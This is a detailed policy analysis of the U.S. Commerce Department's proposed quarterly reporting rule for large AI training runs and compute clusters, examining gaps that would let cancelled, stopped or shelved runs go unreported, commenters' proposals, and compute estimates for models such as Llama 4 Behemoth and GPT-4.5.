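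The draft also changed the wording on large clusters, perhaps by accident. The order covered anyone who possessed one, but the draft's list refers to acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" one. These are all events, so a company that already had its cluster when the rule took effect could have argued that it had nothing to report. The preamble, BIS's introduction explaining the draft, still used "possess".

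Section 702.7 omits the order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations. BIS planned to address those models in a separate survey but gave no date for it. Until that survey, a developer could have trained a specialized biological model with hundreds of times as many operations as that threshold without having to mention it in a quarterly notification.

### The quarterly cycle

Companies would have emailed their notifications on four fixed dates, each time identifying the applicable activities they planned for the next six months.

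| Quarter | Notification due | Plans covered until |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 April | 15 October |
| Second | 15 July | 15 January |
| Third | 15 October | 15 April |
| Fourth | 15 January | 15 July |

Each period would have overlapped the next by three months. If a company decided in March to start a large run in September, the run would have appeared in its April notification and, unless the plan changed, again in July. A run that the company decided on in late April and began in May would not have appeared in any notification before it started. The draft did not define what counts as a plan. It defined "knowledge" by reference to the export control regulations but never used the word in the requirements.

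The notification could be short. Most of the information would have come in the next step, when BIS sent the company questions and gave it 30 calendar days to answer them all. The questions had to cover the order's three subjects (training activities, model weights and red-team results) and a fourth that BIS added: other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. The fourth is the broadest, and BIS's explanatory text wrongly describes it as a requirement of section 4.2.

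These four topics do not include computing clusters, even though the order specifically required owners to report them. BIS could still have asked about clusters, because its questions were not limited to those topics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a California nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wanted the rule to cover clusters explicitly and proposed a fifth topic on their location, capabilities, use and security. Its suggested questions included how much of each cluster a company used for training and how much for running finished models.

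Under the draft, if a notification or an answer was incomplete, BIS would tell the company, which would then have 14 days to submit a corrected version. BIS could repeat this until it was satisfied. If answers were complete but unclear, the company would have seven days to respond to further questions and could request an extension. The draft offered no extension for the main 30-day deadline and set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

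If a company notified BIS on 15 April and received its questions the same day, its answers would be due on 15 May. If BIS immediately asked for corrections, the company would have until 29 May to make them, and if BIS asked for clarification that day, the company would have until 5 June to reply. Even with no delays by BIS, the exchange could last more than seven weeks, and the next notification would be due less than six weeks later. According to Mayer Brown, a company that failed to comply risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

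After its last notification, a company would have had to send BIS a statement each quarter for seven quarters that it had no applicable activities. If its last notification was on 15 April 2025, for example, the statements would have run from 15 July 2025 to 15 January 2027. After seven in a row, the company could have stopped until it had a new activity to report.

The preamble instead describes these seven statements as confirming that a company has "no additions, updates, or changes" since its last report. A company still planning the same run might have no changes to report, but it would have an applicable activity. The difference also mattered for clusters in continuous use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, asked whether companies would have to keep reporting a cluster they had already reported, and CCIA proposed letting them affirm only that it was still operating.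 The preamble seemed to allow something similar, including for companies that had already answered the January survey, but BIS had not written it into section 702.7.

### The past quarter or the next six months?

The most important discrepancy between the preamble and the operative text is the period a notification had to cover. According to the preamble, companies would report activities "that occurred during that quarter" and those planned for the six months after it. The operative text, which would have become law, required companies to identify activities "planned in the six months following notification", but not those they had carried out since their last notification.

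The preamble and the operative text also start the six months on different days. The first quarter ends on 31 March, so under the preamble the April notification would have covered plans up to the end of September. The operative text gives 15 October as the end date in its example.

In *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, Egan, Simon and colleagues at Skadden accepted the preamble's description and told clients that the required information would be "both backward- and forward-looking". BIS probably intended that. The draft partly supports this reading, because companies would have had to notify BIS if they conducted a run as well as if they planned one, and BIS's questions would have covered "ongoing" activities. But a company following the operative text literally could have left out a run it had already finished.

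Such a run could easily fit between two notifications, because a cluster just large enough to be reportable can complete 10^26 operations in about a month. Suppose a company decided on a run on 20 April, started it at once and finished in late May. On 15 April it had no plan to report, and by 15 July the run was no longer planned or ongoing. BIS could have closed this gap by adding "conducted in the preceding quarter" to the final rule. The gap mattered even more for abandoned runs, since a company no longer plans a project it has dropped.

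### How many companies, and how much work?

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The range is surprisingly wide given that BIS had sent out a mandatory survey on the subject eight months earlier. BIS may have kept it vague to protect companies' confidential answers. The agency cited a public tally by Epoch AI, not its own survey, to support its statement that virtually all models in use fell below the threshold.

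BIS expected the number of reporting companies to grow as the technology advanced, although it could limit the growth by raising the thresholds. It estimated 5,000 hours of work a year in total, or about 83 hours per quarter for each of 15 companies. An ordinary BIS industry survey takes a company about 11 hours, according to the agency's 2025 filing, so BIS recognized that this one would be unusually demanding.

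Industry groups said that the estimate was still far too low. CCIA wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA said its members' experience also suggested this. The Chamber of Commerce gave the most concrete explanation, which was that a company would need help from its lawyers and from the staff who manage its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing. The objection is plausible, since 83 hours is about two weeks' work for one person and the answers would have covered security, ownership and red-team results. None of the three groups offered its own figure.

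The likely cost was small for companies of this size. In its 2025 filing, BIS values respondents' time at $57.78 an hour, the pay of a mid-level federal employee, so 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry about $289,000 a year. AI engineers and corporate lawyers are much more expensive, but even if the true cost were 20 times as high, each of 15 companies would pay less than $400,000 a year. The stronger complaint is that the work would have taken up a few specialists' time every three months.

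SIIA also worried about the burden on start-ups. Few could afford a run of 10^26 operations, although the concern would have become more realistic if computing got cheaper and BIS kept the threshold the same. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, argued that the rule could disproportionately burden open-source projects, which don't fit ordinary ideas of who owns and possesses a model. The question about model weights is hard to answer for these projects, since anyone can download published weights.

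### How often should companies report?

Commenters disagreed most clearly about the schedule. The Chamber wanted one report a year. SIIA and CCIA would have accepted one or two, and CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30. CCIA added that quarterly reports would burden BIS too, because it would have to review a lot of material quickly. Americans for Prosperity (2024) announced that its foundation had asked BIS to withdraw the requirements.

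MIRI found the quarterly schedule "generally appropriate" and seems to have regarded six months as the longest acceptable gap between reports. The twice-yearly option from SIIA and CCIA would just have met that standard. An annual schedule would have served the rule's purpose badly because, with a look-ahead of only six months, companies would have had no duty to disclose their plans for the other half of the year. The Chamber's comment did not propose a longer look-ahead to make up for this.

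MIRI was mainly concerned about what might happen between reports. It recommended requiring companies to notify BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if they unexpectedly decided on a run above the threshold or otherwise departed significantly from their stated plans. Otherwise, MIRI warned, developers might have an incentive to start risky runs just after filing a report. MIRI also suggested tying the reporting interval to the typical length of a large training run, and shortening it if companies proved bad at predicting their own plans. The Future of Life Institute's comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), called for a one-week deadline for reporting unforeseen model behavior.

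The two sides' proposals could have been combined. Most of the work that industry complained about was answering BIS's detailed questions, while between reports MIRI mainly wanted a brief notice that plans had changed. BIS could have asked the full set of questions twice a year and required a short email within a week of any decision to start, enlarge or cancel a reportable run. That would have cut the paperwork and given the government more timely information than the quarterly schedule, but no commenter suggested it.

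## What would the reports have shown about an abandoned run?

Under the proposed rule, BIS would often have learned that a company planned a large training run, but the company would not have had to tell BIS that it had dropped the run, or why. Officials could have worked out some cancellations by comparing one quarter's notification with the next, but other abandoned runs would not have appeared in the reports at all. Whether officials could detect a cancellation would have depended largely on when the company changed its mind and whether it had another run to report.

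### No duty to report a stop

Section 702.7, the operative text in the Federal Register, required each notification to list the activities a company planned for the next six months. A company that gives up a run no longer plans it, so its next notification would have left the run out. Section 702.7 did not require the company to explain the omission. If the company had no other applicable activity, it would have emailed BIS to affirm this, without giving reasons.

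The correction procedure would not have required companies to report a later cancellation. BIS could demand a revised version of a notification that was "incomplete when filed". If a company accurately listed a run on 15 April and cancelled it on 16 April, its notification was complete when filed and needed no correction.

The best argument that companies did have to report a stop comes from the preamble. It says companies that had answered the January 2024 survey would have to report "any additions, updates, or changes" since then, and it describes later quarterly reports in similar terms. Two law firms presented this to clients as a general duty. Steptoe (2024) wrote that after its first report a company would have to keep filing additions, updates or changes every quarter, and Wilson Sonsini also expected quarterly reports to describe any changes. Dropping a run would ordinarily count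 as a change. But the phrase does not appear in section 702.7. A preamble can help explain unclear wording in a regulation, but it can't normally add a duty that the regulation leaves out. Even on the law firms' reading, a company could have complied by writing that it no longer planned the run, since neither the preamble nor the operative text required a reason.

Four invented cases show what this would have meant in practice. Each assumes that BIS finalized its draft unchanged and sent its questions a week after each notification, since the draft set no deadline for them.

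### A run cancelled before it began

Suppose a company announces on 3 March that it will start a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 August. On 10 June it cancels the run because investors have pulled out. The planned start falls within the six months covered by the 15 April notification, so the company would have had to list the run there. BIS would have sent questions on 22 April, and by 22 May the company would have had to describe the training it planned and how it would protect the process. On 15 July, with nothing else planned, it would have sent an affirmation of no applicable activities.

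All of that follows from the text. We can also easily infer that BIS would have recognized the affirmation as a cancellation, because a run due to start in August was very unlikely to have finished by mid-July.

With slightly different dates, BIS would have received nothing. If the company had cancelled on 10 April, it would have had no planned run to report on 15 April. BIS would also have received nothing if the company had planned to start on 1 December and cancelled on 10 June. The April notification looked ahead only to 15 October, so the company would first have had to list a December run on 15 July, after it had cancelled the project. BIS would have known only what was in the news about a run that had been public for more than three months.

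Companies don't announce most of their plans, and the draft did not define when an idea becomes a plan. Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, asked BIS to clarify this, giving the examples of an early-stage project inside a start-up and a plan without the resources to carry it out. Companies probably abandon many projects of both kinds, so the definition would have greatly affected how many cancelled runs BIS heard about. BIS would have missed projects that failed for lack of money if only runs with chips and a budget counted as plans, but counting every serious proposal would have brought it notice of many runs that were never likely to happen.

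MIRI, which supported the rule, warned that rapid progress makes it hard for developers to know everything they will do in the next six months. If so, many cancellations would have been routine changes of plan. MIRI also suggested that BIS judge how well companies predicted their own plans. To do that, BIS would have had to find out what happened to each planned run, which would have given it a record of cancellations.

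### A run stopped partway

Suppose a company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, which would take 58 days on its cluster. It stops the run after 6 × 10^25 operations, which is 30 percent of the planned training and 60 percent of the threshold.

| Date | Event | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | The company plans to start training on 10 May | Notification of the planned run |
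| 21 February | Answers to BIS's questions fall due | Details of the planned training and its security |
| 15 April | The company still plans the run | Second notification |
| 10 May | Training starts | Nothing |
| 22 May | Answers to the second set of questions fall due | Details of a run now under way |
| 27 May | The company stops the run | Nothing |
| 15 July | The company has no run planned | Affirmation of no applicable activities |

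For 49 days after the stop, BIS would have had no reason to doubt that training was continuing. From the July affirmation, it could not have told whether the company now had a finished model or had given up less than a third of the way through. A company that followed the operative text literally would also have had nothing planned on 15 July if the run had finished on schedule on 7 July.

BIS might have found out sooner if the company had happened to stop on 20 May and sent its answers on 22 May. The company could not then have truthfully described the run as ongoing or planned. BIS would probably have noticed the conflict with the April notification and could have sent clarifying questions. But the company stopped five days after it answered, and the draft did not require it to update answers that were accurate when given.

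It is also unclear whether this company ever conducted a reportable run. The draft covered "conducting any AI model training run using more than" 10^26 operations, and this run used 6 × 10^25. On the most natural reading, the company planned an applicable activity but never carried one out. One passage in the preamble supports this reading, stating that a run triggers reporting "if it utilizes more than" the threshold. Another passage supports the opposite reading. It defines applicable activities to include "developing, or having the intent to develop" a model above the threshold, and a company can be developing such a model from the first day of training.

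The choice between these readings matters mainly after the run is stopped, because before then the company had to report its plan anyway. If the run's actual total determines whether it counts, no applicable activity ever occurred, so even the preamble's broader duty to report activities "that occurred during that quarter" would not have covered the run. For the same reason, requiring companies to list runs conducted in the preceding quarter would not have fixed the draft. BIS would have had to cover any run that a company started with the intention of exceeding the threshold.

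The same wording would have let some finished models drop out of the reports. A developer could start a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations, decide halfway that the model was good enough, and finish at 9 × 10^25. It would then have a working model but no longer have a run above the threshold to report.

A company with several runs would have been harder to follow. If it listed three runs in April and two in July, BIS could have seen that one was missing. But if it stopped one run and planned another in the same quarter, both notifications would have listed three runs. A run the company stopped, redesigned and restarted might have looked like a single run that was behind schedule. The draft required companies to identify their planned activities but didn't specify a method, and Steptoe concluded that a notification could be fairly general and needed no standard format. BIS could have solved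 much of this by numbering each planned run and requiring the company to account for it until it ended.

A company with several runs would have received questions from BIS every quarter, because each notification led to a new set. If one of the runs had stopped, that might have been less obvious from the notifications, but BIS would have had regular chances to ask about it. A company whose only run had stopped would have sent affirmations, which did not lead to questions.

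### A finished model that the company never released

A shelved model would usually have been the most visible kind of abandoned project, because BIS had to ask about red-team results and the custody of model weights even for unreleased models.

Suppose a company lists a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations on 15 January, starts it on 20 January and finishes on 4 March. In tests that month, the model substantially helps novices grow a dangerous pathogen, and in early April the company decides not to release it. The company plans another run for September, so it files a notification on 15 April and receives questions a week later. By 22 May it would have had to give BIS the test results and describe its safety measures, even if the public never heard of the model. It would also have had to report who owned and held the weights, and how it protected them.

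The draft did not require the company to report that it had shelved the model. BIS might have inferred this when no product appeared, although a company can be slow to release a model it still intends to sell. A company that shelved a model for safety reasons would probably have told BIS, since companies had to describe the "measures the company has taken to meet safety objectives", and withholding a model is arguably one of them. A company that shelved a model because it was too expensive to run would have had no similar reason to say so.

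The reports could also have contained less information about an expensive failure than about a dangerous model. The threshold applied to a training run for any AI model, but the questions about weights and red-team results concerned dual-use foundation models, which by definition perform well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A company whose large model had turned out badly could have argued that these questions did not apply to it. Collecting more information about dangerous models makes sense for an agency concerned with national security, but it would have made the reports a poor source for estimating how often very large runs produce disappointing models.

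The quality of the test results would have varied too. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), a comment from a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, pointed out that the proposed rule's operative text omitted the four hazards listed in the order and the preamble, which included biological weapons and self-replication. The text would have required companies to report results from "relevant" red-team testing without specifying that tests for these hazards were relevant. METR asked BIS to restore the four hazards for companies that had tested for them. It also noted the draft's odd example of measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests", since a model that performs better on a test of how well it helps someone make a weapon is more dangerous.

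Timing is a more serious problem. BIS sent its questions after a company notified it of applicable activities. If the company in this example had not been planning a September run, it could have read section 702.7 literally and sent an affirmation on 15 April. BIS would then have had no scheduled opportunity to ask about the March tests, and it had sent its January questions before the model existed. Under the preamble, the company would have had to report the run it had just completed, which would have avoided this problem. A large developer would seldom have faced this situation, because it would nearly always have been planning its next run.

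A similar gap could have opened later and lasted as long as the company kept the model. Acquiring a large cluster and conducting a large run were applicable activities, but possessing a finished model was not. SIIA asked BIS whether companies would need to keep reporting on models in continuous use, and CCIA's proposed statement of continued operation would have covered both models and clusters. Neither comment clearly addresses a model that nobody is using. After seven quarterly affirmations, a company that had left the field could have stopped writing to BIS while it still held the weights of a dangerous model.

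### A run that fitted between two notification dates

A company could also have decided on a run, trained the model and dropped it between two notifications. The smallest reportable cluster, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, could reach the threshold for models in about a month:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

Suppose a company has no large run planned on 15 April. On 18 April it decides to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and it starts on 22 April. The run passes the threshold on 21 May and ends on 27 May. The model disappoints its developers, who delete the weights on 20 June. By 15 July the company has no run planned or under way.

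The company has clearly conducted a run above the threshold, unlike the company that stopped at 6 × 10^25. The preamble would have required it to report the run in July. But the operative text required companies to identify only planned activities, and a company that wanted to keep the failure to itself could have relied on that wording. If BIS had accepted this reading, it would have received no notice of the plan, the run or the deleted model.

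The 91 days between the April and July notifications are enough for three consecutive runs of 10^26 operations on this cluster. A cluster ten times as fast would need about three days for each run. More runs would therefore have fit between notifications as companies built larger clusters, unless BIS also raised the threshold.

The less frequent reporting that industry groups wanted would have widened this gap too. Anthropic also asked for reports every six months, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI. If notifications were due only in January and July, a company could have completed six runs of this size in a row without having any of them planned on a notification date.

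For such a run, a company usually arranges data, staff and time on a very large cluster months ahead, so it is unlikely to decide on one and start it within a few days. This case was therefore probably rarer than a planned run that a company stopped early. It could have become more common among companies with large clusters of their own, which can switch machines between projects at short notice.

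*Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the youth AI advocacy group Encode Justice, raised a related concern about timing. It cited press coverage of a leading developer that gave its safety team nine days to test a model before release. After further review post-launch, the team judged the model unsafe, although employees' accounts of the reasons differed. Under the quarterly schedule, BIS might have waited two and a half months to learn of such an incident. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to request information outside the schedule, including in the two weeks before or after a large training run. BIS could have used that power in time only for runs it already knew about.

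MIRI's proposed questions about each cluster's training work and total power use could have given BIS another way to find a hidden run. If a company had used a cluster for a month of training that matched none of its notifications, BIS would have had reason to ask about it. Chaudhry, who wrote the Future of Life Institute's comment, proposed that developers report which hardware they used for each applicable activity. He also wanted a national registry of large groups of advanced chips, and suggested that data centers could watch for jumps in use that might indicate a large run.

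Chaudhry also questioned whether the cluster threshold was low enough. He suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be more suitable, because a cluster of that speed would take about a quarter of a year, to the nearest order of magnitude, to train a 10^26-operation model. The training would take 116 days at full speed and 289 days at 40 percent of peak, so a run would almost certainly have been under way on at least one notification date.

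### What BIS could have asked

Companies had no duty to volunteer that a run had stopped, but BIS could have asked them. Its questions could go beyond the listed topics, which already included "other information" about safety and national security risks. Bullock concluded that the rule would give BIS "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities".

BIS could, for example, have asked every company to list the runs it had planned or started since its last report and no longer intended to complete. It could also have asked when each run stopped, how many operations it had used, why the company stopped it and what happened to the weights. The weights matter because developers save copies of them during training. A copy saved after 6 × 10^25 operations may already be a capable model, and an intruder could steal it as easily as a finished one.

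BIS could have asked these questions without amending the rule, but nothing in the draft suggests that BIS intended to, and companies might have resisted. OpenAI's comment, as Bullock describes it, asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. A question sent to every company would have been standardized, but a company that had stopped a run for lack of money could still have argued that its finances had nothing to do with national security. BIS would have had a good reply, since it justified the rule as a study of whether American industry could supply advanced models for defense, and officials would need to know how many of the planned models would never be finished.

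The wording of BIS's questions would also have mattered. MIRI suggested that BIS ask who in a company could order a halt to dangerous development, what criteria they would use and whether the company had rehearsed a halt. These are useful questions about preparations, but a company could answer them all fully without mentioning that it had stopped a run the month before. BIS would have had to ask directly about past runs to require companies to disclose this.

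A company whose only run had stopped would have sent an affirmation, and the draft did not provide for BIS to ask questions after an affirmation. If officials had suspected there was something to find, BIS could probably have sent the company a separate one-time survey under section 705, like the one it sent in January 2024.

### Proposals that would have closed some of the gaps

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, proposed several changes that would have exposed more abandoned projects. It wanted each company's first notification to summarize all its applicable activities to date, not just those in the latest quarter. Later reports would have covered changes to the safety and security measures for past, ongoing and planned activities. These proposals would have included models that companies had finished and shelved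 before the rule took effect. They would also have made it harder to omit a run that a company had trained and dropped between two notifications. But a run that stopped at 6 × 10^25 operations could still have gone unreported, because it might never have counted as an applicable activity.

The institute also wanted companies to report unforeseen behavior within a week of discovering it. Chaudhry defined such behavior as dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably have expected from the company's planned activities. If the company had stopped its run on 27 May because the half-trained model showed an alarming new ability, it would have had to tell BIS by about 3 June instead of sending an uninformative affirmation in July. The proposal would have made no difference if the company had stopped because progress was slow or the budget had run out.

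For shelved models, the most useful proposal was Chaudhry's call for more detailed red-team results. He wanted companies to submit raw data and anomalous results, along with anonymous profiles of the testers showing their expertise and any conflicts of interest. In his example, 100 biologists find that a model makes it 10 percent easier, on average, to obtain a biological weapon. Ten of them might have found a 20 percent improvement and another ten none. An average would hide the results that worried the company most, and those results might be why it shelved the model. With the raw data, BIS could have judged for itself whether the tests explained the decision.

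The institute's proposed confidential channel for workers could have helped in all four cases, because it did not depend on what the company had to report. An engineer could have told BIS about a run that fell between two notifications or about a safety concern that ended a project early. However, the channel was for behavior that posed national security risks, so an employee would have had little reason to use it to report that a run had ended because the model was mediocre.

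Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, made a similar proposal and added regular interviews. Each quarter, BIS would have chosen employees from several teams at each developer and asked them about its models, their capabilities and any safety or security concerns. Interviews have an advantage over a complaints channel for finding abandoned runs, because an employee doesn't have to decide that something is wrong before speaking to the government. An official who had seen a run in the January notification could have asked an engineer what happened to it.

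Several groups wanted faster notice of important events, but most were thinking of sudden progress. Palisade proposed a five-day deadline for reporting major capability improvements with imminent implications for national defense. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that companies also report outside the quarterly schedule to capture "spur-of-the-moment or rapid breakthroughs". A company that had abandoned a run would usually have had no breakthrough to report.

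MIRI's proposal for prompt reports of "deviations from the stated plans" comes closest to requiring notice of a termination, since stopping a run the company had told BIS about is a deviation. MIRI's example was an unexpected new run, so it may not have been thinking of cancellations. But if BIS had adopted MIRI's wording, the company that stopped on 27 May would have had to report the change within about a week.

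BIS would have learned from such a notice that a run had ended, but it would have depended on the company for the reason. A developer that stopped a run because of a frightening test result could have blamed a chip shortage, and BIS would have had little basis for doubting that from a single notice. Palisade's proposed channel addressed this problem by inviting employees to tell BIS if their company's reports were inaccurate or misleading.

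## Were real abandoned runs large enough to be reported?

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the best-documented case, was probably too small. The company reportedly finished this flagship model and then shelved it in 2025, and training it took about half the computing set by the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI's attempts to build GPT-5 probably included at least one run above the threshold, but that run seems to have led to a product. Other cases are harder to judge, because developers publish the details needed to estimate a model's size for only some releases and have little reason to publish them for failures.

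### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth on 5 April 2025, while it was still training the model. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) lists 288 billion active parameters, nearly two trillion parameters in total, and a data mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. The usual formula uses only the active parameters:

6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25

Epoch AI arrives at the same figure but calls it preliminary because Meta had not finished training. Mistakenly using the total parameter count would give 3.6 × 10^26, which would make Meta's run look reportable.

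The token count is the weakest input because Meta gave it for the Llama 4 training mixture as a whole and did not say how much of the mixture Behemoth processed. The model would have needed about 58 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, nearly twice the published figure. Meta also wrote that it used 32,000 chips, each achieving 390 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 5.2 × 10^25 operations take 48 days and 10^26 take 93. Meta did not say how long the run lasted, so the hardware figures can't rule out a larger total.

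After the first stage, Meta trained Behemoth further with what it called large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from graded results. This stage would have needed nearly as much computing as the first to bring the total above 10^26. That is unlikely for a model from early 2025, because developers had until recently used about 100 times as much computing for the first stage as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

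The public learned what happened to Behemoth through the press. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) covered the delay in May. In July, sources told the New York Times that Meta had finished training the model but delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests, and that testing stopped when the company set up a new AI laboratory. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* relays that account and quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying the company had not "released everything we've developed historically". By August, the new team had abandoned Behemoth and was building a different model from scratch, according to another Times report summarized in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again*.

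Behemoth was therefore a shelved model, and Meta shelved it after Trump revoked the order. Meta would probably not have had to report the run even if the order and the proposed rule had been in force. A company that owned only those 32,000 chips might not have had a reportable cluster either. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second. If the chips were Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the period, their combined theoretical peak was about 3.2 × 10^19 in 16-bit arithmetic and roughly double that in the faster 8-bit arithmetic Meta used.

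### OpenAI's Orion runs

Orion was OpenAI's code name for its project to produce GPT-5. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had conducted at least two large training runs for Orion, each lasting months, and that new problems arose each time (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*). PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* recounts that the project had by then been under way for more than 18 months and that Microsoft had expected the model by mid-2024.

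One of these runs probably became GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 and which Epoch AI thinks was likely an attempt at GPT-5. Epoch AI has published two conflicting sets of figures for it. Its list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold. That figure apparently comes from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too low by that much, the model was above the threshold.

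The other set, from Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending, describes the hardware. It estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. An H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips achieved 40 percent of that, the low figures give

40,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26

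and the high figures give 5.6 × 10^26. Even at 30 percent of peak, the low end falls only slightly short of the threshold, at 9.2 × 10^25. The hardware evidence is the better guide here. Epoch AI itself relied on it to estimate the cost of the run, explaining that it knew more about the cluster and the duration than about the number of operations. GPT-4.5 was therefore probably reportable, and OpenAI trained it while the order was in force. But the only mandatory questions BIS had sent by then dated from January, about four months before the run is thought to have started.

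The size of the Orion run that did not become GPT-4.5 is much less certain. A run at 40 percent of peak would take 73 days to reach 10^26 operations on 40,000 H100s, or 29 days on 100,000. A failed run lasting "months" on either cluster could easily have crossed the threshold. If OpenAI made the attempt earlier, on a cluster like GPT-4's, the total might have been closer to GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25.

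### Claude 3.5 Opus and Arrakis

In 2024 Anthropic announced that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, but it never did. Epoch AI's list has no entry for the model, so its size can only be guessed from related models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the smaller model in the same family, took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, the next Opus released, is a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. If training Claude 3.5 Opus took a number of operations between those two estimates, it could have been above or below the threshold.

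Even if a company never releases a larger model, it can use it to train smaller ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model", which rules out the use of Opus to train it.

In an older case, OpenAI engineers began work on a model called Arrakis in late 2022, hoping to run ChatGPT more cheaply than GPT-4 would allow. The company had scrapped it by the middle of 2023, according to Victor and Holmes in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*. Arrakis was less efficient than expected, and the decision to drop it disappointed some Microsoft executives (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI made that decision months before Biden signed the order. Arrakis was also very unlikely to have been large enough to be reported, since it would have needed nearly five times as much training compute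 as GPT-4, the company's best model at the time.

### When models first passed the threshold

Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 training operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, a few weeks after the order was revoked (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). The table compares Grok-3 with other models on Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025. The confidence labels are Epoch AI's.

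| Model | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | High precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | 52% | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% | Speculative |
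| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | High precision |

The order was less premature than the release dates suggest. Running at 40 percent of peak performance, even 200,000 H100s would have needed 67 days for a run of Grok-3's size, so xAI must have started training before the revocation. If the estimates for Grok-3 and for GPT-4.5's hardware are right, American companies carried out at least two reportable runs during the order's 15 months. Both took place after the January 2024 survey and before any quarterly rule could have taken effect.

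In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 models above the threshold by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its conservative scenario gave about 10 for 2027, and its aggressive scenario about 80. A firm count for late 2026 is hard to find because developers disclose so little. In an undated summary that links to polling data from July 2026, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. But according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so companies have most likely trained larger models since then without publishing enough for outsiders to measure them.

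Epoch AI counts only publicly known models. It expects the largest models of any period to become public eventually, which is reasonable for successful ones. Behemoth is on the list because Meta announced it before finishing it. If Meta had waited for the test results, outsiders might have had no parameter count to put into the formula.

### Computing that the threshold counts badly

The threshold worked best for models that got nearly all their abilities from one long first stage of training. Developers began to move away from that pattern while the order was in force. Epoch AI writes that around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more from reinforcement learning, producing "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering. It estimates that these methods can achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the first-stage training. In its example,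 a developer that would have spent $200 million on the first stage and $2 million on later training could match the result by spending $20 million and $2 million.

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 outperformed the older model on many useful tasks, including coding. If OpenAI had shelved both, GPT-4.5 would have been more likely to be reportable, even though it was the weaker model.

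The proposed rule did count reinforcement learning as training, but the amount of computation is hard to calculate. The model first generates many attempts at a problem, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and then learns from some of them, which takes about six. A developer that counted only the learning step could leave out most of the computation. Outsiders who estimate the total from the hardware have to account for chips running far below their peak while a model is generating text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5 to 20 percent of peak for reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the first stage of training.

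When one model generates synthetic data to train another, it is unclear which model's total should include that computing. Meta used Behemoth as a "teacher" for Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model trained partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters, so training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 3.1 × 10^24 operations. Running the same tokens once through Behemoth would take 1.7 × 10^25, more than five times as many. Meta avoided much of that extra computing by training the two together, so the same operations served both models. The order and the proposed rule left open whether to count them for Behemoth, Maverick or both. The example also shows that a company can shelve a model and still use much of what it learned in products.

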